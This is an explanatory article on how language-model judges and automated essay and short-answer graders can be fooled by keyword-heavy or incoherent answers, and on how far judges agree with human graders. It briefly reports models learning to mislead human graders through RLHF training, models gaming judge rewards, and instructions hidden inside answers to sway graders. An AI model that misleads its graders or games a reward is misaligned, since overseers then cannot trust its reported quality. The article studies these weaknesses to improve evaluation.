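# Language-model judges and human graders: when automated grading rewards keyword-heavy but incoherent answers

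## How a language model grades an answer

A language-model judge is a language model that grades text, usually written by another model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to score answers on benchmarks and to supply the reward when they train new models. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human graders are slow and expensive, and because Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

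That finding concerned ordinary chatbot answers. Some judges pass incoherent answers that contain every word a grader would look for.

### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the grading process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). x is the text to grade, and C is the context around it, which includes the task, the criteria and perhaps a known correct answer. ⊕ joins the two into one input. P is the language model, and E is the evaluation it generates, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. The formula contains no separate grading mechanism, and the model generates the verdict as part of its continuation of the input text.

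*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a judge that grades summaries of news articles. The judge's input starts with the task, which is to rate one summary on one quality. It then gives a definition of that quality on a scale from 1 to 5, three grading steps that the model itself wrote beforehand, the article and the summary. It ends with a form that has one blank to fill in. The judge gave a summary of a story about the footballer Paul Merson a coherence score of 2.59.

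The fraction comes from the model's uncertainty. A judge that prints a single digit tends to print the same one (often a 3) for many different texts, and the ties hide real differences. Liu and colleagues therefore multiplied each possible score by the probability the model gave it and summed the results. With probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05 on the scores 1 to 5, the sum is 2.6. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities, so they ran it 20 times and used how often each score appeared as an estimate.

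### Four forms of judging

Most judges take one of four forms. The examples below all concern the question "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?"

| Form | What the judge receives | Example of a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one answer | Question and one answer | "6 out of 10" |
| Choice between two | Question, answer A and answer B | "B is better" |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Question, a known correct answer and the answer to grade | "Agrees with the reference: correct" |
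| Rubric | Question, one answer and a list of weighted criteria | "Names chlorophyll: met, 2 points. Explains where the yellow comes from: not met, 0 of 3 points" |

Giving each answer a single score requires the fewest calls to the judge, one per answer. In a typical template, such as the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge is told to reason step by step and then give one whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. Because one number covers several qualities, a strong impression on one can hide a failure on another. Zheng and colleagues also warned that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes.

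A grader that chooses the better of two answers doesn't need a stable scale, and its judgments can track expert opinion more closely. The review *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a study in which attorneys graded legal answers of several known quality levels. The attorneys recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly when they compared answers in pairs, but barely did so when they scored them with a rubric. An automatic grader built on GPT-5.4 also followed the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared pairs.

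When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems, and the verdict can depend on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped them, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65 percent of cases. Their remedy was to ask twice and count a win only if the same answer won in both positions. An incoherent answer can also win if the other answer is just as bad, unless the prompt allows a verdict such as the "both bad" tie that Gu and colleagues list.

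A reference answer helps most when the judge might not know the correct answer, or might be misled by the answers it is grading. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a maths problem about a bookshop, with a correct total of $280, and two answers to grade, $115 and $295. GPT-4 endorsed $295, and in its explanation it added 100, 90 and 90 to get that figure. It answered $280 when asked the same question on its own, so it could solve the problem but was misled by the answers it was grading. Over ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. The count fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. It fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the two answers, then included that solution in the grading prompt as the reference.

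*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives another reason to supply a reference: it should discourage a preference for long or irrelevant text.

Rubric grading replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the judge assigns exam points against defined criteria and levels. On HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, the judge marks each criterion "met" or "not met". But different judges apply the same criteria differently. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared two judges on HealthBench and found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific items and stricter on the holistic ones, so no single correction could align their scores.

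A rubric also requires only what it states. For example, "Names chlorophyll" is a presence criterion, which an answer meets by containing something specific. A sentence that mentions chlorophyll can meet this criterion even if it makes no sense.

### From counting words to reading them

Automatic grading is older than language-model judges, and the earlier methods rewarded matching words by design. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed scoring a machine translation by how close it is to human translations. The method counts how many of the machine translation's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a human translation. It then combines the four proportions and lowers the score if the translation is too short. A match counts no matter where it appears in the sentence.

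The designers knew that counting matching words could be abused. Their example was the candidate "the the the the the the the", compared with a reference about a cat on a mat. All seven words occur in the reference, so a plain count gives 7 out of 7. They capped the credit for each word at the most times it appears in any single reference, which cut the score to 2 out of 7. They included longer sequences to reward word order.

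Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU reward word order only within short runs of words. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn took a translation that began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and cut it wherever a pair of neighbouring words appeared in no reference translation. Shuffling the pieces keeps every matching pair, and a version that began "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm to the American plane" received an identical score. The translation had 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs, so it split into 8 pieces, which gives at least 8! = 40,320 orderings with a similar score.

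ROUGE, the equivalent for summaries, measures how much of a human-written summary reappears in a machine-written one. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin showed that the version that counts shared two-word sequences can miss a reversal of meaning. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", it gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, because each shares only the pair "the gunman". Lin also offered a variant that follows word order across the sentence, which scores them 0.75 and 0.5 respectively. This variant still compares only strings of words and does not represent who killed whom.

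Language-model judges were meant to fix the tendency of BLEU and ROUGE to reward incoherent text that contains the right words. They don't need a reference answer, which matters for open questions, where two good answers may share few words. They also process the whole text in order, and the prompt can ask them to grade coherence. Liu and colleagues told their GPT-4 judge that a summary "should not just be a heap of related information". On a standard set of summaries, its coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 for three versions of ROUGE.

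Two results temper that expectation. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that on summaries of computer code, the older measures, including BLEU, tracked human scores better than the judges did, though neither tracked them well. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9 percent of the time. The padded answers were still readable, so the experiment tested repetition rather than nonsense, but it showed that a judge could treat more on-topic words as more substance.

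### Keyword-heavy answers

A keyword-heavy answer contains the words a grader expects but does not make the claims those words would express. Here is an invented example beside a coherent answer to the same question.

| Coherent | Keyword-heavy |
|---|---|
| As daylight shortens, the tree stops making chlorophyll, the green pigment. What remains of it breaks down, and the yellow carotenoids that were in the leaf all summer show through. | Chlorophyll is the daylight of the pigment carotenoids in autumn. Green and yellow are important to the leaf because chlorophyll pigment, and carotenoids process the daylight for colour change. |

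Both answers mention daylight, chlorophyll, green, pigment, yellow and carotenoids, but only the left one explains anything. Both would get full marks under a rubric that rewarded naming chlorophyll and carotenoids. A rubric that rewarded explaining where the yellow comes from would separate them, provided the judge checked for the explanation and not for its vocabulary.

The right-hand answer lacks coherence because its sentences cannot be understood and do not fit together into an answer to the question. Summarization researchers often define coherence a little more narrowly. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), people rated fluency, the quality of individual sentences, separately from coherence, the quality of all the sentences together. The broader definition is more useful here because keyword-heavy text can fail at either level.

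Such text is rare in ordinary use, but it turns up under stress conditions, which are settings that push output away from ordinary text. Examples include attacks on the grader, training a model against the judge, and steering. During training, the model may learn which words raise its score. In steering, researchers change a model's internal activations while it writes, to push its text towards a concept. A robust system keeps working under conditions like these, but rubric judges often do not. The review of legal grading cites a study in which attacks that hid instructions inside an answer succeeded 56.9 percent of the time on average.

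### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge and careful human graders go through the same 1,000 answers, and take the human verdict as correct. Of these answers 960 are ordinary and 40 are keyword-heavy. The human graders accept 720 of the ordinary answers and reject the other 240, along with all 40 keyword-heavy ones. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Human graders accept | Human graders reject | Total |
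|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 696 | 56 | 752 |
| Judge rejects | 24 | 224 | 248 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The 56 answers at the top of the second column are false passes, answers that the judge accepts and a careful human grader rejects. The usual measures all come from this table:

- Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of all answers on which the two verdicts match: (696 + 224) / 1,000, or 92 percent.
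- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that human graders confirm: 696 / 752, or 93 percent. (BLEU's "precision" is something else, a share of matching words.)
- Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes: 696 / 720, or 97 percent.
- Specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects: 224 / 280, or 80 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. The judge passes 75.2 percent of the answers and the human graders accept 72 percent. If their verdicts were independent, the judge and graders would both accept 54.1 percent of answers and both reject 6.9 percent, which makes 61.1 percent agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.920 − 0.611) / (1 − 0.611), or 0.79. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correction matters most when nearly all the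 answers are good. If 95 in 100 are good, a judge that passes everything has 95 percent agreement but a kappa of 0.

The judge looks respectable by any of these figures, but it does badly on keyword-heavy answers. It grades 912 of the 960 ordinary answers correctly, or 95 percent, but wrongly passes 32 of the 40 keyword-heavy ones, or 80 percent. Its overall accuracy is still 92 percent because keyword-heavy answers are only 4 percent of the total, though they account for more than half of the false passes.

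The 92 percent accuracy depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. If half the answers were keyword-heavy, as they might be in a stress condition, the same judge's accuracy would fall to 57.5 percent, even with the same error rates.

### The model under test and the judge that measures it

Many experiments that use judges are behavioural evaluations, which test a model by what it writes or does in response to prompts, without looking at its internals. Adding a stress condition to such an experiment raises the questions of whether the tested model still gives good answers and whether the judge can still tell good answers from bad ones. The judge's scores cannot answer both, because a high score could mean either that the model's answers stayed good or that they got worse and the judge missed it.

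At the rates from the example, a large drop in quality can barely change the score. Suppose a model normally gives 90 good answers in 100 and 10 keyword-heavy ones. The judge passes about 87 of the good answers and 8 of the others, for a score of 95. Under stress, the model gives 50 good answers and 50 keyword-heavy ones. The judge now passes about 48 and 40, for a score of 88. The share of good answers has dropped by 40 points, but the score has dropped by only 7. A team that had found its judge 95 percent accurate on ordinary answers could reasonably report that the model had barely changed.

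## How far judges agree with people, and people with each other

Researchers test how well a judge grades ordinary answers by having people grade the same answers and counting how often the verdicts match. People don't always agree with each other, so most studies also compare one person's verdicts with another's.

### The MT-Bench result

The best-known agreement figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on writing, maths, coding and other subjects. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, showed them in pairs to 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, and gathered about 3,000 votes. When GPT-4 and a human grader both named a winner, they agreed 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two human graders.

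Those percentages leave out ties, including comparisons in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. On the first question of each conversation, that left 859 of 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. Random guessing among three verdicts would produce 33 percent agreement. Correcting for that rate as Cohen's kappa does gives about 0.49 for GPT-4 with people and 0.45 for people with each other. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 67 percent of the time.

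Agreement also depended on how much the two models differed in quality. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70 percent of comparisons between closely matched models, and on nearly all comparisons in which one model was much better. A test that mostly pairs strong models with weak ones will therefore make a judge look better than a test of closely matched models would.

A judge such as GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because any one person sometimes holds a minority view. Suppose that in every comparison nine people in ten prefer the same answer. Two people picked at random will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that always picks the majority's answer will agree with a random person 90 percent of the time, whether or not the majority is right.

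### Marking trivia answers

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, chose a task on which people rarely disagree. Nine models answered the same 400 trivia questions, and graders marked each answer correct or incorrect against a list of accepted answers. Three people graded a sample of 1,200 answers, and on average they matched the majority verdict 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers then tested eleven language-model judges and two string-matching graders, one of which required the response to be identical to an accepted answer and the other to contain one.

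The study used Scott's pi to measure agreement, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. People agreed with each other at 0.96. The best judges, Llama-3 70B, Llama-3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with people at 0.87 or 0.88, and a small judge, Mistral 7B, did so at 0.66.

Much of this gap did not show up in raw agreement. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80 percent of answers but had a pi of only 0.59. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90 percent of answers gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score. Even the best judges were off by up to 5 points.

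Most of the judges were lenient. Thakur and colleagues assumed that each judge gives the right verdict on some share of the answers and marks each of the rest correct with a fixed probability. For a judge that is neither lenient nor strict, that probability would be 0.5. They estimated it at 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. JudgeLM-7B, which was trained specifically to judge, was strict, at 0.19. Llama-2 70B also passed many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

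The best judges most often failed to reject incomplete answers. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey. On questions like this, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98 percent of answers that named a wrong person, but only 34 percent of answers that were too vague, such as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth". Llama-3 70B rejected only 23 percent of the vague answers. The example contains nearly all the expected words but doesn't specify which Edward, Mary or Elizabeth.

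A grader that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models correctly. The method that looked for an accepted answer anywhere in the response had a pi of 0.64, yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. The ranking is reliable when the grader makes the same errors about every model. It can fail when the grader makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's, which is a risk if only one of the models is under a stress condition.

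### Twenty tasks, very different results

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, looked at a much wider range of tasks than trivia questions, which have short answers and an answer key. They took 20 datasets that people had already graded, with more than 70,000 items in total, and had 11 models grade them again, in most cases with the instructions the people had received. The strongest judge, GPT-4o, had an average kappa with people of 0.28 on tasks where graders chose a category, and an average rank correlation with them of 0.50 on tasks where graders gave a score.

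Individual results vary widely around the averages. In the examples below, the last column is the agreement between a single human grader and the group's combined verdict.

| What the graders judged | Measure | GPT-4o and the group | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary is faithful to its source (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of machine-written recipes | rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
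| English-to-German translations (2020) | rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversations on set topics (Topical Chat) | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On recipes, GPT-4o matched the group of human graders better than an individual person did. On chatbot safety, it agreed with people less often than chance would predict, but people also agreed poorly with each other. On Topical Chat, its agreement with people was close to chance even though people agreed fairly well with each other, so human disagreement doesn't explain that result.

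All the judges agreed with people more on text written by humans than on text written by models, although judges usually grade model-written text. They also did worse on text designed to mislead them. On LLMBar, a test in which the judge must pick the answer that follows an instruction, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary pairs of answers and 0.58 on adversarial ones. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, fell from 0.72 to 0.20.

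Clearer instructions have done little to bring judges' scores closer to people's. Bavaresco and colleagues tried adding examples, rewording the prompts and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but none of these consistently improved agreement. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts with three levels of detail on eight datasets. The shortest asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5, the next also named a quality such as coherence, and the longest defined that quality and described what earned each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people was 0.41 with the shortest prompt and 0.47 with each of the others, so the definition and scoring descriptions added almost nothing to naming the quality.

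The same researchers also tested perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and needs no grading instructions. Text that resembles the model's training data tends to have low perplexity. For qualities of the writing itself, such as fluency, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for the judge's scores. Part of a judge's agreement with people may therefore come from a preference for text that resembles its training data, and not from applying the criteria in the prompt.

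### Agreement with which people?

A judge's agreement score also depends on who the human graders are. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on their tasks with numerical scores, every judge they tested agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They tentatively suggested that non-experts rely more on surface features, which models also pick up easily.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that the same judge can look fairly good or useless depending on which people it is compared with. The  study used SummEval, the set of news summaries on which Liu and colleagues had tested their GPT-4 judge. Three experts and five crowdworkers had each graded the same 1,600 summaries, and the dataset keeps the two groups' scores separate. Narayanan had the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 score every summary. Its coherence scores correlated at 0.57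 with the experts' average and 0.03 with the crowdworkers'. Results for the other three qualities were similar.

On coherence, each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not clicking at random. But the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.04 with the crowdworkers', which was no better than the judge's. As the judge grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed below 0.06.

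The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have measured different things. Sixteen summarisation systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between systems accounted for 18 to 34 percent of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1 percent of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, which varied more with the article. The crowdworkers' scores would be of almost no use to a team looking for the best system.

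Narayanan argues that an agreement figure can't support a conclusion about a judge unless it comes with a description of the human graders. The evidence comes from only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. The experts also followed a different procedure, grading in two rounds and seeing each other's first scores before the second, so expertise may not explain the difference between the groups. The study doesn't establish which group was right. Still, Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite result, and the two studies together make "agrees with humans" hard to interpret on its own.

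### Repeatable scores can be wrong

Teams sometimes check a judge by running it again to see whether the score changes. This avoids the cost of human graders, but it tests only whether the judge is repeatable. It doesn't test validity, which is whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured how far judges agree with people and how far people agree with each other. GPT-2, a very small and old language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions, and nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Two small judges run locally, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each answer three times.

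| | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more repeatable judge matched people less closely on every measure, but the two correlations are too uncertain to rank the judges by, with 95 percent intervals of 0.15 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.49. Human disagreement can't explain the poor match, because the average correlation between pairs of the nine people was 0.967. That is unusually high, and may partly reflect how easy it was to tell GPT-2's good answers from its bad ones. Both judges were again lenient.

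Repeated runs can reveal random error, but not an error that the judge makes every time it grades the same answer. Averaging doesn't remove that kind of error either. Tiwari used the average of the three scores, and Llama-3 8B's grades were still 23 points too high. A judge that gave every answer 70 would be perfectly repeatable, but its scores wouldn't separate good answers from bad ones. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency when the answers were swapped from 65 to 77.5 percent. They didn't make this their standard prompt, partly because the judge might have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

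Asking a second judge is a better check, but it has a similar weakness. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, compared five judges on feedback for dental hygiene students. They caution that judges can agree and still be inaccurate, for instance because they share a bias. Disagreement is more informative, since it means at least one judge is wrong. Recent models still disagree on simple tasks. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), judges had to decide whether an answer refused a request, warned of harm or told the user to be careful. The researchers predicted that every pair of judges would agree at least 85 percent of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77 percent of answers.

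Agreement among people doesn't guarantee validity either. SummEval's crowdworkers agreed with each other well enough to pass the usual reliability checks, and so did its experts, but the two groups' scores were almost unrelated. At least one group must have measured something other than the quality readers would expect.

### When experts disagree or make mistakes

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers used a 1-to-5 scale to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. The task is hard even for specialists. After a first reading, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance.

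The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues went through the transcripts to find out why people had disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, accounted for 23 percent, and different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility accounted for 21 percent. Some of the disagreement was therefore error that a conversation could fix, but more of it was difference of opinion.

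To build a test for judges, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion, and limited how often any proposal could appear. On the 92 remaining pairs, other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time. These pairs were selected because people were likely to agree about them, so the rate is a poor guide to how often experts agree on research proposals in general. A stricter check, using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83 percent but covered just 50 pairs.

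The best judge, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. The other models were statistically no better than chance, though each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way because there were so few pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

One cause resembles the problem with keyword-heavy answers. Each proposal responded to a question, but graders were instructed not to focus on how well it answered that question. The judges often did so anyway, and when both proposals responded to the same question, their explanations relied on that question in 42 percent of cases. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

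People and judges might both do better with more time. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* estimated that people had spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which matches the published schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals. The reader also pointed out that Fable 5 had written little and had no web search.

Models can also mislead the people who grade them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems under time limits. People accepted more wrong answers from models that had been trained on human approval than from the same models before that training, although the training had not made the models better at the tasks. An automated judge that always agreed with these people would have made the same mistakes.

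Some votes in the MT-Bench study could have gone wrong in a similar way. When a human grader disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the grader GPT-4's verdict. Graders called it reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34 percent. Those willing to change may have noticed a mistake or given up a sound judgment, and most of the questions had no reference answer that could settle which.

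Human labels can also have more ordinary problems. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* discarded one file of human labels because it was identical to another. It also had its human graders confirm that they had not used AI, since checking a model judge against AI-produced labels would only compare one model with another.

### What "as good as a person" can mean

When people disagree, "as good as a person" can mean at least three things. In the loosest sense, which Zheng and colleagues used, the judge agrees with a random person as often as another random person would. A judge can meet this standard by predicting the majority, as the nine-in-ten example showed, and the standard gets easier to meet as disagreement increases.

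A stricter standard requires the judge to match the group's combined verdict as closely as a member of the group does. On SummEval, a single expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with those of the other two, and the best judge reached 0.55 with all three, so the judge fell short. On the recipes in the table above, GPT-4o met the standard. Both standards depend on who is in the group.

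The third sense is that the judge is right as often as a person is. Checking this requires an independent source of right answers, such as the answer key in the trivia study. The research proposals in TASTE have no answer key, so TASTE can measure only agreement with experts, and a low score doesn't by itself prove poor judgment.

For the first two senses, DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the experts' agreement with each other. They have not yet tried this rule with real experts. The rule is less strict when the sample is small, because a small sample can hide a large difference. On a test the size of TASTE, a judge that scored 70 percent might well pass as equal to people who scored 77 percent.

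Equal agreement rates can also hide different kinds of error. In TASTE, one researcher sometimes misread a proposal, and a colleague who had read it properly could point that out. In the trivia study, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B both passed most of the incomplete answers, so comparing their grades would seldom have revealed the mistake.

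## Exam answers made of the question's own words

A student who doesn't know an answer can still fill the space with words from the question. Testing organisations have studied this problem for decades, because students can learn any trick that reliably earns marks.

Three types of program grade written exams, and a trick that fools one type may fail on another. A feature-based engine measures properties of the text, such as length and vocabulary, and combines them into a score. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a small one, trained further on answers that people have graded. A prompted judge, like most of the judges described so far, is a general-purpose model that receives its grading instructions as text.

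### The early essay engines

Ellis Page developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s. He accepted that a computer could not measure good word choice directly, but it could count uncommon words, which better writers tend to use. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) argues that later engines still relied on such stand-ins. One of these engines was e-rater, built by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Its features included grammar errors, the rarity and length of words, and the number and average length of the essay's sections. Linear regression weighted the features so that their sum came close to human scores.

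ETS researchers tested how easily people could exploit these stand-ins. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, asked writing experts and others to fool e-rater, and told them how it worked and which cue words it looked for. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, 27 people wrote 63 essays. The writers predicted that e-rater would overrate 30 of these, and it overrated 26, eight of them by two points or more on a six-point scale. The most effective trick was to repeat paragraphs several times. Some writers also succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that used relevant words and complex sentences.

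The same research team had found that e-rater scored ordinary GRE essays within one point of a human grader 93 percent of the time. On the essays written to fool it, that rate fell to about 65 percent. Agreement between two human graders fell much less, from 99 to 92 percent, so difficulty alone does not explain e-rater's drop.

In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator to fool automated graders. It turned one to three keywords into grammatical gibberish full of long, rare words. One essay contained the sentence "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession." Perelman submitted such essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. Of the 38 that received a score, 16 got the maximum of 6 and none got less than 4. Perelman's web page about the experiment, *BABEL Generator*, lists each essay's length.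 The four shortest, all under 540 words, were the only ones to score 4, while 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had more than 950 words.

ETS repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version included a measure of discourse coherence, but its scores were still much too high. The researchers attributed this to the regression, which added up signs of good writing without checking whether the combination was normal. An essay with varied sentences, a huge vocabulary and no spelling errors therefore scored well even if it made no sense.

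Cahill and colleagues trained a separate detector on e-rater's features. It correctly sorted all 41,260 test essays into BABEL and student work, and it flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 other student essays. Human graders had given nearly all the flagged essays the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. But the task was easy because BABEL's unusual vocabulary hardly overlapped with the students'. They acknowledged that an essay mixing nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch.

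They also tested a more general measure, the average relatedness of every pair of content words in an essay. BABEL essays scored lower than student essays because their words were mostly unrelated. This measure ignores word order, so it would probably miss a keyword-heavy answer whose words all come from one topic.

Perelman objected that the detector solved a problem that didn't exist, since no student could run BABEL in an exam room. Students could still learn to pad essays and memorise rare words, though it is less clear how much that would have helped them. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study that replaced up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 percent of the scores didn't change. Perelman pointed out that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

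The GRE also had a safeguard that the practice website lacked. Wendler and Bridgeman explain that a person scored every essay and e-rater only checked that score. If the two disagreed, a second person read the essay, and the final score came from the human graders alone.

### Bluffing on a medical exam

Graders of short medical answers look for a specific fact and largely ignore style, so padding should be less useful. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025), Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues tested whether students could bluff in other ways. Most of the researchers worked at the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American organisation that develops medical exams. They had 36,735 real responses to 71 questions. Each question gives a short description of a patient, called a vignette, and asks for something such as the most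 likely diagnosis. One vignette describes a man with tingling fingers, weak limbs and no reflexes two weeks after a respiratory infection, and the correct answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome.

The grader was ACTA, a fine-tuned classifier. It converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for responses with similar meanings. It then finds the most similar human-graded response and, if the two are similar enough, assigns the same grade. On real responses, ACTA's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.98 out of 1.

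The researchers simulated students who didn't know the answer in three ways:

- They sampled words from the vignette, sometimes in their original order and sometimes only medical terms. For the patient above, such an answer might be "tingling infection weakness reflexes" (an invented example).
- They had ChatGPT summarise the vignette.
- They combined the correct answer with plausible wrong ones, which the exam's rules mark as incorrect.

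The table shows the share of these answers that each grader passed. The researchers trained two further versions of ACTA on simulated answers labelled as incorrect, and also prompted GPT-4 to judge the answers.

| Simulated answer | Original ACTA | ACTA trained on all three kinds | ACTA trained only on the other two kinds | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the vignette | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
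| Summary of the vignette | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Right and wrong answers mixed | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

The original ACTA was worst at rejecting mixed answers, which are readable and list the right diagnosis among several guesses. Passing them means failing to enforce a rule against multiple guesses. Words sampled from the vignette are much closer to a keyword-heavy answer, and ACTA passed about one in 16 of these. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Baldwin and colleagues that found a similar pattern. In that study, words and summaries taken from the vignette succeeded 6 to 16 percent of the time, while lists with one correct answer succeeded 57 percent of the time. A student with partial knowledge therefore had much more to gain than one who could only copy from the vignette.

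The risk also depended on the question. The researchers plotted the embeddings of real and simulated answers to two questions. On one question, many simulated answers lay among the correct ones, so ACTA was likely to match them to a correct answer. On the other, the simulated answers lay mostly apart from the correct ones, so ACTA could reject them more easily.

The study doesn't establish why the two questions differed, but shared vocabulary is a likely reason. If the correct answer repeats a term from the vignette, or uses a closely related one, words copied from the vignette will resemble that answer. The Guillain-Barré vignette doesn't name the syndrome, so copied symptoms should be less similar to the correct answer. Mixed answers resemble correct ones on any question because they contain a correct answer. The plots may also exaggerate the overlap, since they reduce each embedding to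 two dimensions, and points that are far apart in the full embedding can appear close together.

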